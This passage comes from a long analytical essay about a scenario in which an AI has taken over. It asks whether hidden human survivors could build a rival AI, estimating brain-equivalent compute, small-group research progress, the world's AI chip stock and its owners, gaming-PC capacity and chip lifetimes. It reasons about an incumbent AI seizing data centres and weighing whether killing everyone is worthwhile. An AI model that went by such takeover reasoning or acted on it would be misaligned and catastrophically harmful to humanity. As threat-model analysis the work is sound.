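The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Cotra's scepticism about the lifetime anchor rests mostly on the methods available in 2020. If 10^24 FLOP or a little more had been enough with those methods, some company would probably have trained such an AI and made a fortune. That is a good argument, but it leaves open what better methods could do. Cotra expected methods to improve only slowly. Astral Codex Ten identifies this as the forecast's main mistake, because efficiency roughly tripled each year instead of growing by the 30% Cotra expected.

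### Why a graphics card may not be enough

A brain's wiring is sparse: each neuron connects to only a few thousand of some 86 billion others, and most neurons are silent at any given moment. A graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. If programmers represent the brain's wiring as such grids, most of the entries are zeros, but the card still multiplies them. If one entry in ten is a real synapse, 10^14 synapses take up 10^15 entries. Working through all of them 100 times a second requires 10^15 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

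Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. At one byte per synapse, storing the brain's connections takes 100 terabytes, the memory of more than 4,000 RTX 4090s or 1,250 H100s. The cards also have to read those bytes quickly enough. An RTX 4090 can read about 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, so if signals cross synapses 10^14 times a second and each crossing needs a fresh byte, the job takes about 100 cards. Companies get around this limit by processing many pieces of text at once and reusing each number they read, but a single mind that processes one moment at a time has fewer chances to do so.

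Byrnes replies that an AI doesn't have to store a number for every synapse. Perhaps a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds the sort of knowledge found in a 2022 language model, and Byrnes thinks that knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 gigabytes, which an RTX 4090 can read through 100 times a second. In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader brought up Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That is more than the card's 24 gigabytes, but Byrnes kept the 75%. People use only a small part of what they know at any moment, so the rest could perhaps stay in the PC's ordinary memory.

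Another critic, Jacob Cannell, estimates that training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics cards because of the memory required. As Byrnes understands the objection, a system that stores its knowledge more compactly needs more arithmetic to use it. Byrnes tests this by comparing GPT-3 with the brain. He estimates that GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10^11 FLOP for one learning step, while the language areas of a brain use ten times as much in the third of a second that a thought might last. The usual rule of six operations per weight puts GPT-3's step closer to 10^12 FLOP, so the brain would use only about three times as much. That difference is well within the error of such guesses, but the comparison still gives no sign that the brain's bulky storage saves arithmetic.

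These objections matter more if the AI has to copy the brain closely. If it must reproduce the wiring, the hardware needed grows from one gaming card to between a hundred and a few thousand. That is tiny by the AI industry's standards but a big change for people in hiding, because a thousand RTX 4090s draw about 450 kilowatts.

### The starting point that evolution supplied

The lifetime calculation leaves out the roughly 600 million years of selection that produced the newborn's brain. If researchers had to repeat that search from scratch, they would need closer to 10^41 FLOP than 10^23, which is more computation than any group of survivors could ever perform.

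Survivors probably wouldn't have to repeat much of evolution's computation. Natural selection is a wasteful way to search, because populations are far larger than the search needs and luck plays a large part in which animals survive. On Cotra's figures, animal brains together perform about 10^25 FLOP every second. AlphaStar learned to play a complicated game well with only as much computation as those brains perform in a hundredth of a second.

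The result of the search is also compact, since the human genome holds about 750 megabytes and only part of it concerns the brain. Byrnes thinks a small team could find the essential settings by trial and error, but Cotra doubts anyone could do so quickly. A network grown from so short a description would perform millions of operations per weight, compared with one to a hundred in ordinary networks. If such designs were easy to find, researchers would already be using them to save money.

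Both could be right, since a recipe can be short and still take decades to find. The search has to be done only once, so survivors who inherit the recipe would need only enough computing for one lifetime of learning. Without it, they would also have to do the search, and nobody can say how much computing that would take.

### A home computer or a data centre

The brain proves that an efficient method exists, but we can't infer from it when people will find one. In a discussion that Byrnes quotes, MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, said he would not be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got AGI running on a 1995 home computer, but he thought getting close might take a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes knows of no written argument for the claim.

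Byrnes thinks that current methods lack some important ideas, and that once people have them, the hardware requirement will drop to something like a gaming PC. If he is right, we should expect a break in the trends at some point, when a system learns from about as much experience as a person gets. He thinks a start-up or a university group could well build it first, because people do far more tinkering on small clusters than on huge ones. Within a few years, the method would run on hardware already in people's homes. Nvidia had sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s by January 2023, apparently mostly for gaming PCs.

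Others expect capability to keep depending on large-scale training. Boaz Barak (2022), in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, guesses that an AI able to replace many office workers would need at least 10 to 100 trillion weights, 10 to 100 times as many as the models of the time. Since the training text has to grow in proportion to the model, a model 100 times larger takes 10,000 times as much computing to train. At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per weight, training a model with 10 trillion weights takes roughly 10^28 FLOP, or 100,000 human lifetimes of computing at Byrnes's rate. Barak doubts that size alone would be enough, and hopes for training methods whose computing needs grow more slowly.

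On this view, small models keep improving but stay well behind the largest ones, and the minimum computing needed for any given ability falls gradually. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run is consistent with this view. If Grok 4 counted as human-level, efficiency gains of between 1.57 and 10 times a year would still cut the training compute needed to match it from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to 10^23 in about four to 19 years.

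So far, large-scale training has done better than Byrnes expected. In 2023 Byrnes was quite confident that matching von Neumann would take important new ideas. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten found no change of paradigm since 2020. The nearest thing to one was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and scaling had otherwise continued to work predictably. By September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* was reporting a new mathematics record for GPT-6 Astra. The claim that human-level AI has to wait for a new paradigm is now much harder to defend.

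The success of large models is weak evidence about whether a method that needs much less computing exists, because a training run sets only an upper limit on the computing needed. More computing also doesn't reliably produce a better model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, notes that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model without being markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. The best evidence against a method that needs much less computing is that many clever people have had billions of dollars to gain from finding one and, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, haven't found it. That should lower anyone's estimate of how soon such a method will be found, but it can't rule one out, because the brain is an example of one.

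The danger to the incumbent would depend heavily on when such a discovery was made. If somebody published the method before the takeover, a survivor with a few gaming PCs and a copy of the paper could build a human-level AI, which could then work day and night on building a superintelligence. If nobody had found the method by then, the survivors would have to discover it themselves with whatever people and machines they had left, so the same PCs would be far less dangerous.

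## Can a small group improve AI methods without large experiments?

Survivors who lacked a method as efficient as the brain's would have to improve the methods they had. Researchers do this mostly by running experiments, and a group with few chips could run only a few small ones. Whether that matters depends on how much computing useful discoveries have required so far.

### Thirty-six innovations

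*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Both developers described their training in unusual detail, so Barnett could trace each method to the paper that introduced it. For each paper, Barnett added up the computation used to train all the reported models and noted the top speed of the researchers' hardware. The experiments reported in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine, whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of an H100. A single H100 at top speed could repeat those experiments in about 11 hours.

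Barnett then asks how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under a legal limit on computing. They could have developed about half if no project could use more computation than the training of GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and also about half if nobody could use more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. Barnett also thinks the count overstates their effect, because researchers with less computing would use it more carefully or run their machines for longer.

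Only about a dozen of the 36 innovations stay within both limits, but a small group would not need all the others. Most of those that took little computation but a lot of hardware are ways of splitting a training run across many chips, which is no use to a group with only eight. One of them used the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

The experiments are getting bigger, though. Among innovations that took a measurable amount of computation, that amount grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, and the speed of the hardware grew by a factor of 2.14. Computing per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. None of the eight innovations from 2024 fits under the GPT-2 limit. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks limits at that level might slow progress. The experiments may have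 grown simply because companies used the chips they had, in which case a group with fewer chips could go back to smaller tests. But if researchers have already made most of the discoveries that need only small experiments, survivors would face a harder search than the inventors of the Transformer did.

The experiments reported in all 36 papers total about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A hundred H100s could do that in six months at top speed, or in about a year at the speeds chips reach in practice. The total leaves out failed experiments, which researchers rarely publish. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. If the 36 papers likewise report only a tenth of the computing their researchers used, the hundred chips would need about ten years at practical speeds.

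### Improvements that look useless in small tests

Barnett's count gives a minor refinement the same weight as the Transformer. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each innovation helps. It separates improvements that help about equally at any scale from scale-dependent ones, which may even harm small training runs. From published results, it estimates that the Transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 20 to 50, and mixture-of-experts designs by 7 to 11. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, and rotary position embedding, which encodes each word's position, cut it by only about 1.7 each.

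The team then trained two smaller versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights. They added one change at a time and measured how much computation the model needed to reach the same loss as the plain version. A figure below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
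| Rotary position embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention is a faster way of doing the same arithmetic. The last two changes reduce the memory or the work a model needs to relate the words of a text to one another, and the team classes both as scale-dependent. (They left out mixture-of-experts designs, which were impractical at this size.)

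Josephson, a member of the team, concludes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the largest advances "couldn't just be scaled up" from smaller versions and needed a lot of computing to develop and validate. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to scale-dependent innovations. If that is right, a group with few chips would find only modest improvements and would discard its best ideas because they failed in small tests.

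I doubt that the experiments can bear this much weight, and two model sizes are very few.

The two scale-dependent changes did less harm in the larger model, but neither beat the plain model at either size. The improvements that should help equally at any size helped much less when the model roughly doubled in size.

The Transformer is an awkward example for Josephson because its benefit, though it grew in later, larger runs, was already obvious in an experiment that almost any group with a modern chip could run. The estimate of 20 to 50 comes from the original paper, where translation models trained with 3.3 × 10^18 and 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP matched rivals that had used more than 20 and 50 times as much. One H100 at top speed could train the smaller model in under an hour and the larger one in under seven. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may first find a scale-dependent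 method in a small experiment.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress in methods hasn't slowed even though fewer projects can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now means dozens or hundreds of H100s. A gaming PC falls far short of that, but a group with a hundred H100s would have about what Josephson thinks is enough to spot promising ideas.

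### Muon, from eight chips to a trillion weights

Inventing a method can be a very different job from learning how well it works in large models, as the history of Muon shows. Muon is an optimiser, a procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. The standard optimiser, AdamW, works out the adjustment for each weight separately, while Muon treats a layer's weights as a grid and adjusts the grid as a whole.

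The optimizer Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, which Prime Intellect describes as a community benchmark where people compete to train a model with 124 million weights as efficiently as possible. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the optimizer improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35. Runs take minutes on eight H100s, so an entrant can try dozens of ideas in a day.

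Finding out how much Muon helped elsewhere took much longer. Some researchers claimed that it doubled training speed. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned and compared eleven optimisers on hardware they rate at about 12 H100s. The advantage of the best ones, including Muon, over AdamW fell from a factor of 1.4 for models with 100 million weights to 1.1 for models with 1.2 billion. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon needed 10 to 15% less training text than AdamW for models of up to 4 billion weights.

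The Chinese company Moonshot AI then used Muon to train a model with a trillion weights. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), training could become unstable because the scores that determine which words the model attends to could grow far too large, so the engineers added a correction that shrinks the scores whenever they pass a threshold. In 2026 a revised version of Muon did better, saving 20 to 30% at 1.2 billion weights according to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), and it still beat AdamW at 8 billion. But in November, Li, Gai and colleagues found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) that with enough pretraining text, models trained with AdamW end up better after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Larger models needed less text per weight for AdamW to overtake Muon.

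Survivors would need to know only whether a method works in the largest training run they could do. They would still be taking a risk, because a group that spends most of a year's computing on one run can't test the method at full size first, and may have to rely on tests a hundred times smaller. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, Muon lost most of its advantage as training runs grew by about that factor.

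### Research under a lasting limit

A group that never gets more people or chips has another problem, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* helps to describe. The paper, by Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation organisation METR and eight other economists and researchers, starts from a standard model of innovation. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI methods and *R* the research effort, which includes both people and computing. Then, with a suitable choice of units,

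yearly growth rate of *A* = *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

The exponent *λ* is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. By the paper's figures, efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which implies that *λ* and *β* are about equal. If so, the industry kept up a steady pace only by roughly tripling its effort each year. With fixed effort, progress slows. If *β* is 1, for example, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before.

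AI could in principle make up for the missing people. The paper mainly examines whether AI systems that help with AI research could keep progress accelerating without more staff or chips. In a rough calculation, this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up, which works out at 9% per point since early 2025, but the paper treats their figure as an overestimate. The gain per point seems to be rising, so a stored model might be a more useful assistant if it was trained later.

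The paper also gives an extreme example of how a shortage of computing could stop progress altogether. Write *T* for the computation available for training, and suppose that

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Better methods then raise capability only until *A* equals *T*, after which the group needs more chips. The group could avoid this by using methods that suit small runs, which the paper suggests researchers under a lasting limit might turn to. Barnett also finds it plausible that strict limits would push researchers towards such methods, and expects researchers to stop unpromising experiments sooner.

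DeepSeek partly tests this idea, because American export controls restricted its access to the best chips. It trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 31 million chip-hours on better chips to train a Llama model that was no stronger. But DeepSeek still had far more hardware than survivors in hiding could expect to have, and its most valuable methods work best in large training runs.

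The NanoGPT speedrun is a closer match. According to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, contributors cut the training time on eight H100s from 45 minutes to 3, and the text needed from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, about a fourteenth as much, for a model of roughly the same size. Much of the improvement came from combining methods that others had already published, and the target is only to match the smallest GPT-2, so the speedrun is weak evidence of how far new ideas could go. It does suggest that a small group starting with a mediocre training recipe could improve it a lot with very little hardware.

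### How many people, and what they know

Nobody publishes a count of the researchers who can advance the best AI methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but gives no separate figures for researchers.

The author lists of Barnett's 36 papers suggest that any one discovery needs very few people. Eight people wrote the Transformer paper, and six of the 36 papers have only one or two authors. Noam Shazeer co-wrote the Transformer paper, wrote another of the 36 alone, and also introduced multi-query attention. Rico Sennrich co-wrote two of the others. A dozen survivors this capable could be more useful than a thousand ordinary engineers.

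But these lists include only ideas that succeeded. Many other small teams published ideas that nobody adopted, and it took a whole field to test them all and keep the good ones. Even DeepSeek developed only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogues for DeepSeek-V3, and Barnett suspects that companies cite their own work too readily. An isolated group could not borrow from other groups' new papers.

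A small group could still use existing methods. All 36 methods are public, and Wen and colleagues also released their code and training records, so a stored disk could preserve much of what a newcomer needs. The biggest gaps in the public record are the methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and post-training in general. For instance, researchers have published little on how the results of reinforcement learning improve with more computing, so survivors without inside knowledge would have to work that out for themselves.

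Mertens and colleagues tried to measure what companies keep secret. Differences between developers explain 14 to 18% of the variation in performance across the 809 models they studied. They estimate that DeepSeek uses computing 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. But these figures combine engineering skill with good training data and the use of stronger models to train weaker ones, so they don't show how much survivors would lose without the engineers.

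Part of that skill is knowing which settings to distrust. Wen and colleagues found that changing one number, the learning rate, in the published GPT-3 recipe could double the training speed of a model with 100 million weights. Several research teams had compared their own methods with the unchanged recipe, and so had overrated those methods. Wen and colleagues also found that one optimiser can be ahead of another for much of a run and behind at the end. An experienced engineer would check for these problems, while a beginner with the same papers might lose months of scarce chip time discovering them. Weapons designers also depend on unwritten knowledge.

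### What tens or hundreds of people could achieve

The innovation model gives a rough idea of how fast an isolated group could make new discoveries. Suppose that 5,000 researchers had been producing the efficiency gain of 1.57 times a year that Patel and Han measured in small runs, and that each survivor has as much computing as each of those researchers had. The 5,000 is invented. The starting pace then depends on how much of the larger field's work was duplication:

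| Isolated group | No duplication (*λ* = 1) | Heavy duplication (*λ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people | 0.5% a year | 5% a year |
| 500 people | 5% a year | 15% a year |

These rates would fall as improvements got harder to find. They also exclude the gains from catching up with published practice, which could be much larger for a group of beginners, as the speedrun shows.

If Barnett's history is a good guide, fifty capable people with a few dozen H100s could test most of the kinds of idea that matter to them, and the higher rates are plausible. Ten years at 5% a year would still cut the computing they need by only about a third. Five hundred people, including former staff of a leading company, might cut it by a factor of three or four in that time. If Josephson is right, fifty people would exhaust the small improvements and miss the large ones. Five hundred with several hundred H100s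 could recognise some scale-dependent methods, but would need larger training runs to get the full benefit.

A breakthrough that worked in small runs would change all these estimates. Eight people developed the Transformer with less computing power than a single H100 provides, but the whole field has not since found another method that saves as much in small runs. If the field makes such a discovery about once a decade, a group with a hundredth of the researchers would have a chance of about 0.1% a year if no research is duplicated, or 1% if much of it is. Over 30 years, that is a chance of between 3% and 26%. The true chance could be higher, because few people have looked for such methods, or lower, if the easy ones have already been found. Even 3% is far more than the one in ten million at which killing everyone became worthwhile for the incumbent in the earlier example, though a breakthrough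 alone would not give the survivors a rival AI.

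## How many AI chips exist, and who holds them?

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI accelerators with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Sales since then have probably doubled the total, to about 40 million by autumn 2026. A group with a hundred H100s would have one part in 400,000 of the world's stock.

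The world's stock of AI chips has grown so fast that estimates go out of date within months. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the total computing power was equal to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Epoch AI also estimated that capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval: 2.7 to 4.1). Growth has since slowed a little. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a roughly sixfold rise in 2023.

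The figure of 40 million is an extrapolation. Voronoi, which publishes charts of other people's data, gives figures for the last quarter of 2025 that imply sales of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If quarterly sales then grew at 2.5-fold a year, or about 26% a quarter, the first three quarters of 2026 added

5.7 + 7.1 + 9.0 ≈ 22 million

which brings the total to 42 million. A shortcut gives the same answer. Companies had sold about 16 million by the end of September 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, since both calculations use Epoch AI's sales data.

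### From revenue to chips

Nvidia doesn't announce how many chips it sells each quarter, but it does announce what it earns from them. Epoch AI takes that revenue, splits it among the chip models with the help of the company's remarks to investors, and divides each part by the model's price. Its figures for the third quarter of 2024 show the arithmetic:

$19.8 billion of H100s and H200s ÷ $25,000 each = 791,000 chips

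$3.3 billion of H20s ÷ $12,000 each = 274,000 chips

The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so each one counts as one H100-equivalent. Nvidia designed the much slower H20 to comply with American controls on exports to China. Each H20 counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents, so the 274,000 H20s add only 41,000.

One public statement from Nvidia provides a check on Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia said it had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 4.3 million Hoppers, excluding the versions for China, and 2.5 million Blackwells. That is close for a method based on prices and investor calls, but a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, so these differences could make the world total nearly a million H100-equivalents too low.

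Chip numbers for the other makers are harder to estimate. Google has mostly kept its TPUs, so Epoch AI estimates their number from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them. It is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips, which rest on indirect evidence, and it has no revenue model for Huawei. Most of its ranges run from about two-thirds to about one and a half times the central estimate.

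Quarterly figures up to about October 2025 add up to 20.7 million physical chips, with the computing power of 18.1 million H100s. Nvidia's chips account for 63% of that computing power, Google's for 17%, Amazon's for 10%, AMD's for 6% and Huawei's for 4%. Google's share is growing quickly. In the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s and twice the computing power shipped the quarter before (You, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*).

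### Owners, users and countries

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the stock at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. TPUs make up almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents.

| Owner, end of 2025 | Share of stock | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
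| Google | 25% | 5 million |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 46% | 9 million |
| Chinese companies | 5% | 1 million |
| xAI's two Colossus sites | 3% | 550,000 |
| Everyone else | about 20% | about 4 million |

The last row is the total minus the other rows. It includes specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which have large data centres of their own, and many smaller owners.

The people who know most about training AI mostly don't own the chips they use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably had access to more than a million, but both rent nearly all of their computing from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Together with xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, they probably used less than half of the world's operating accelerators. The rest were used for jobs such as choosing which posts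 and advertisements people see, and running open-weight models. A surviving group of OpenAI researchers would therefore know how to train a leading model but have no data centre. Technicians at an ordinary cloud company might have tens of thousands of accelerators but no colleague who had trained such a model.

Computing power is similarly concentrated by country. Bogaart and her colleagues report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The 10% is based on customs records and Chinese production, whereas the 5% in the table is an estimate of what Chinese companies had bought by the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. The two figures cover different periods and count different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure smuggling.

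Single sites have grown even faster than the stock. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the largest was a Google site in Nebraska with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1, which xAI built in Memphis, reached 100,000 that September and 200,000 the following February. A site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana later reached about 700,000, with 1.1 gigawatts of power and a capital cost of $35 billion, by Epoch AI's figures. The largest is now Colossus 2, also in Memphis, and its owner has been aiming for about 1.4 million. If the record keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach 1.3 million in November 2026. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

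### A smaller share of a much bigger stock

Everyone outside the five American companies owned 37% of the world's accelerators by computing power in early 2024 and 29% by the end of 2025. Their holdings still grew sixfold, from roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents to 5.8 million, because the world's total stock grew from about 2.5 million to 20 million.

Nvidia sold about a million A100s, the model before the H100, in 2022 and 2023, including a version for China. Each has about a third of the computing power of an H100, so together they make up less than 2% of the computing power sold by October 2025. Still, a server with eight A100s is a powerful machine for a university or a small firm. As big companies replace their A100s with faster chips, second-hand ones should become easier for small buyers to get.

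Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that 86 sites hold 44% of the world's AI computing power. If the world's stock is 40 million H100-equivalents, those sites average about 200,000 each, and more than 20 million are elsewhere. Some of those are in large data centres that Epoch AI hasn't added yet. Six weeks earlier, Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported a share of only 27% for a list of 60-odd sites. An AI that seized all 86 sites would still have taken less than half of the world's AI computing power.

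Smuggling spreads chips further, and to people with a strong reason to hide them. Dealers get round American export controls by buying chips elsewhere and shipping them into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, whose work Epoch AI cites, estimate that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s reached China this way in 2024, though the figure is very uncertain. News reports suggest that at least tens of thousands followed in 2025. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to catch up with American companies. Building a rival AI would take far fewer. A small research group might use a hundred H100s, and 100,000 in unrecorded hands would be a thousand times that number.

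### Gaming cards and ordinary computers

Graphics cards for games use the same kind of chip as many accelerators, and far more people own them. Nvidia's published specifications allow a direct comparison between the H100 and the RTX 4090:

| | RTX 4090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed in 16-bit AI arithmetic | 1.65 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Memory | 24 gigabytes | 80 gigabytes |
| Speed of reading memory | 1.0 × 10^12 bytes/s | 3.35 × 10^12 bytes/s |
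| Fastest link to a neighbouring chip | 6.4 × 10^10 bytes/s | 9 × 10^11 bytes/s |
| Power | 450 watts | 700 watts |

The table lists the RTX 4090 at twice the 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s that Byrnes used, because it includes the card's matrix units, circuits that only multiply grids of numbers. Neural networks consist mostly of such multiplications, so the higher figure is fairer here. At that speed, six RTX 4090s match one H100 on paper but draw almost four times as much power.

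The gap is wider in practice because of memory and the links between cards. Six RTX 4090s together have more memory than one H100, but it is split across six cards, so a model too big for one card has to pass data between them. H100s do this over a dedicated connection. The RTX 4090 has none, so its data goes through the PC's ordinary expansion slots at about a fourteenth of the speed. This hardly matters when running a small model that fits on one card, but it can leave the cards idle much of the time when training a large one.

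Most gaming cards are also much weaker than an RTX 4090, which was the most expensive in its range. A rough estimate of the whole stock starts from sales of about 35 million graphics cards for desktop PCs in a typical year. Suppose that 100 million of the cards sold in the past five or six years still work, and that the average one reaches 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about what a cheap card such as the RTX 4060 manages:

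10^8 cards × 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s = 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s

That equals the combined top speed of 3 million H100s. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of three, and including gaming laptops would raise it.

PCs without a separate graphics card are weaker still, but there are even more of them. Manufacturers sell about 250 million PCs a year, so roughly a billion are no more than four years old. If a typical PC's built-in graphics circuits manage 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, it would take 500 PCs to match one H100, and all billion would match 2 million H100s. These PCs also read their memory slowly, and most have 8 to 16 gigabytes, shared with everything else the computer is doing.

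On these assumptions, home and office computers add up to about 5 million H100-equivalents, equal to an eighth of the accelerator stock of autumn 2026. They are spread over hundreds of millions of buildings in almost every inhabited place on Earth, so no plausible disaster would destroy all of them and leave people alive. But they would be hard to gather, since survivors would need about 6,000 RTX 4090s or more than 30,000 average gaming cards to match 1,000 H100s.

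### Where the counts are weakest

Nearly every figure for the accelerator stock comes from Epoch AI, so an error in its method would affect most of them at once. The totals are still the most reliable figures, because sales of hundreds of billions of dollars appear in company accounts. The number of chips in operation is less certain. Epoch AI's author guesses that between 12 and 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, depending on how long installation takes. The sales data also leave out smaller chipmakers and most chips from before 2022, and Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips. These omissions change the total very little because growth has been so fast. About 60% of the computing power in the data came from chips sold in 2025.

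Small holdings are much harder to track. Nvidia often sells chips to server makers, which sell to cloud companies or dealers, which may resell the machines. No public register records where each chip ends up. Epoch AI puts a significant minority of the stock under "Other" and has no complete list of these owners. Satellite images and building permits reveal a site with its own substation, but not a few racks in an office basement. Evidence about smuggling comes mainly from court cases and journalism, according to Epoch AI, and successful smugglers are the least likely to appear in either.

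Even in China, which many analysts study closely, estimates can miss many chips. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because the data cover only verified systems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total in two ways, by counting every chip China could have obtained by any route and by working backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. The second method misses chips held by anyone who has released no models, which would include most hoarders.

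These gaps matter more to the incumbent than an error of several million chips in the total. An AI with access to the private records of Nvidia, its dealers and the cloud companies could fill many of the gaps, but a sales record identifies only the buyer, who may have sold the chip, lost it or lied about where it was going.

### What 1% and 0.01% amount to

| Share of the stock | End of 2025 (20 million) | Autumn 2026 (about 40 million) |
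|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 H100-equivalents | 400,000 H100-equivalents |
| 0.01% | 2,000 H100-equivalents | 4,000 H100-equivalents |

One percent of the autumn stock would equal 400,000 H100s, or 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s, the fastest Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's data. That is more than the whole of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. To leave survivors with only 0.01%, an incumbent would have to destroy, seize or disable 9,999 of every 10,000 accelerators, weighted by computing power. The survivors would still have the equivalent of 4,000 H100s, which could be 1,600 B300s in 200 servers. If Grunewald and Fist are right, smugglers took at least 100,000 H100s and A100s into China in 2024 alone.

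## How long would surviving chips work, and could new ones be made?

AI chips probably last longer than three years under heavy use, though three years is often claimed as the maximum. If that claim were true, survivors who spent ten years on a project would have almost no working chips left to finish it. Google has reported eight-year-old TPUs running at full load, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired a server with A100s, a chip from 2020. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the three-year claim to an anonymous investor's post quoting an anonymous Google architect, whom a research firm was probably paying to sound authoritative.

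### Failure rates in large fleets

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), unexpected problems interrupted the job 419 times in 54 days. Faulty chips caused 148 of the interruptions, which works out at

148 ÷ 16,000 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 6% of chips a year

Another 72 came from the memory attached to the chips, and including them raises the rate to 9%. Both figures are upper limits on the chips lost, because a chip that crashes often works again after a restart. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study of 256 chips.

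Meta's newer figures are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a job on about 32,000 chips. At eight chips to a server, faults in the chip itself affected about 0.8% of chips a year, and memory faults affected another 2.4%. But Meta now removes malfunctioning chips early, so some failing chips are not counted.

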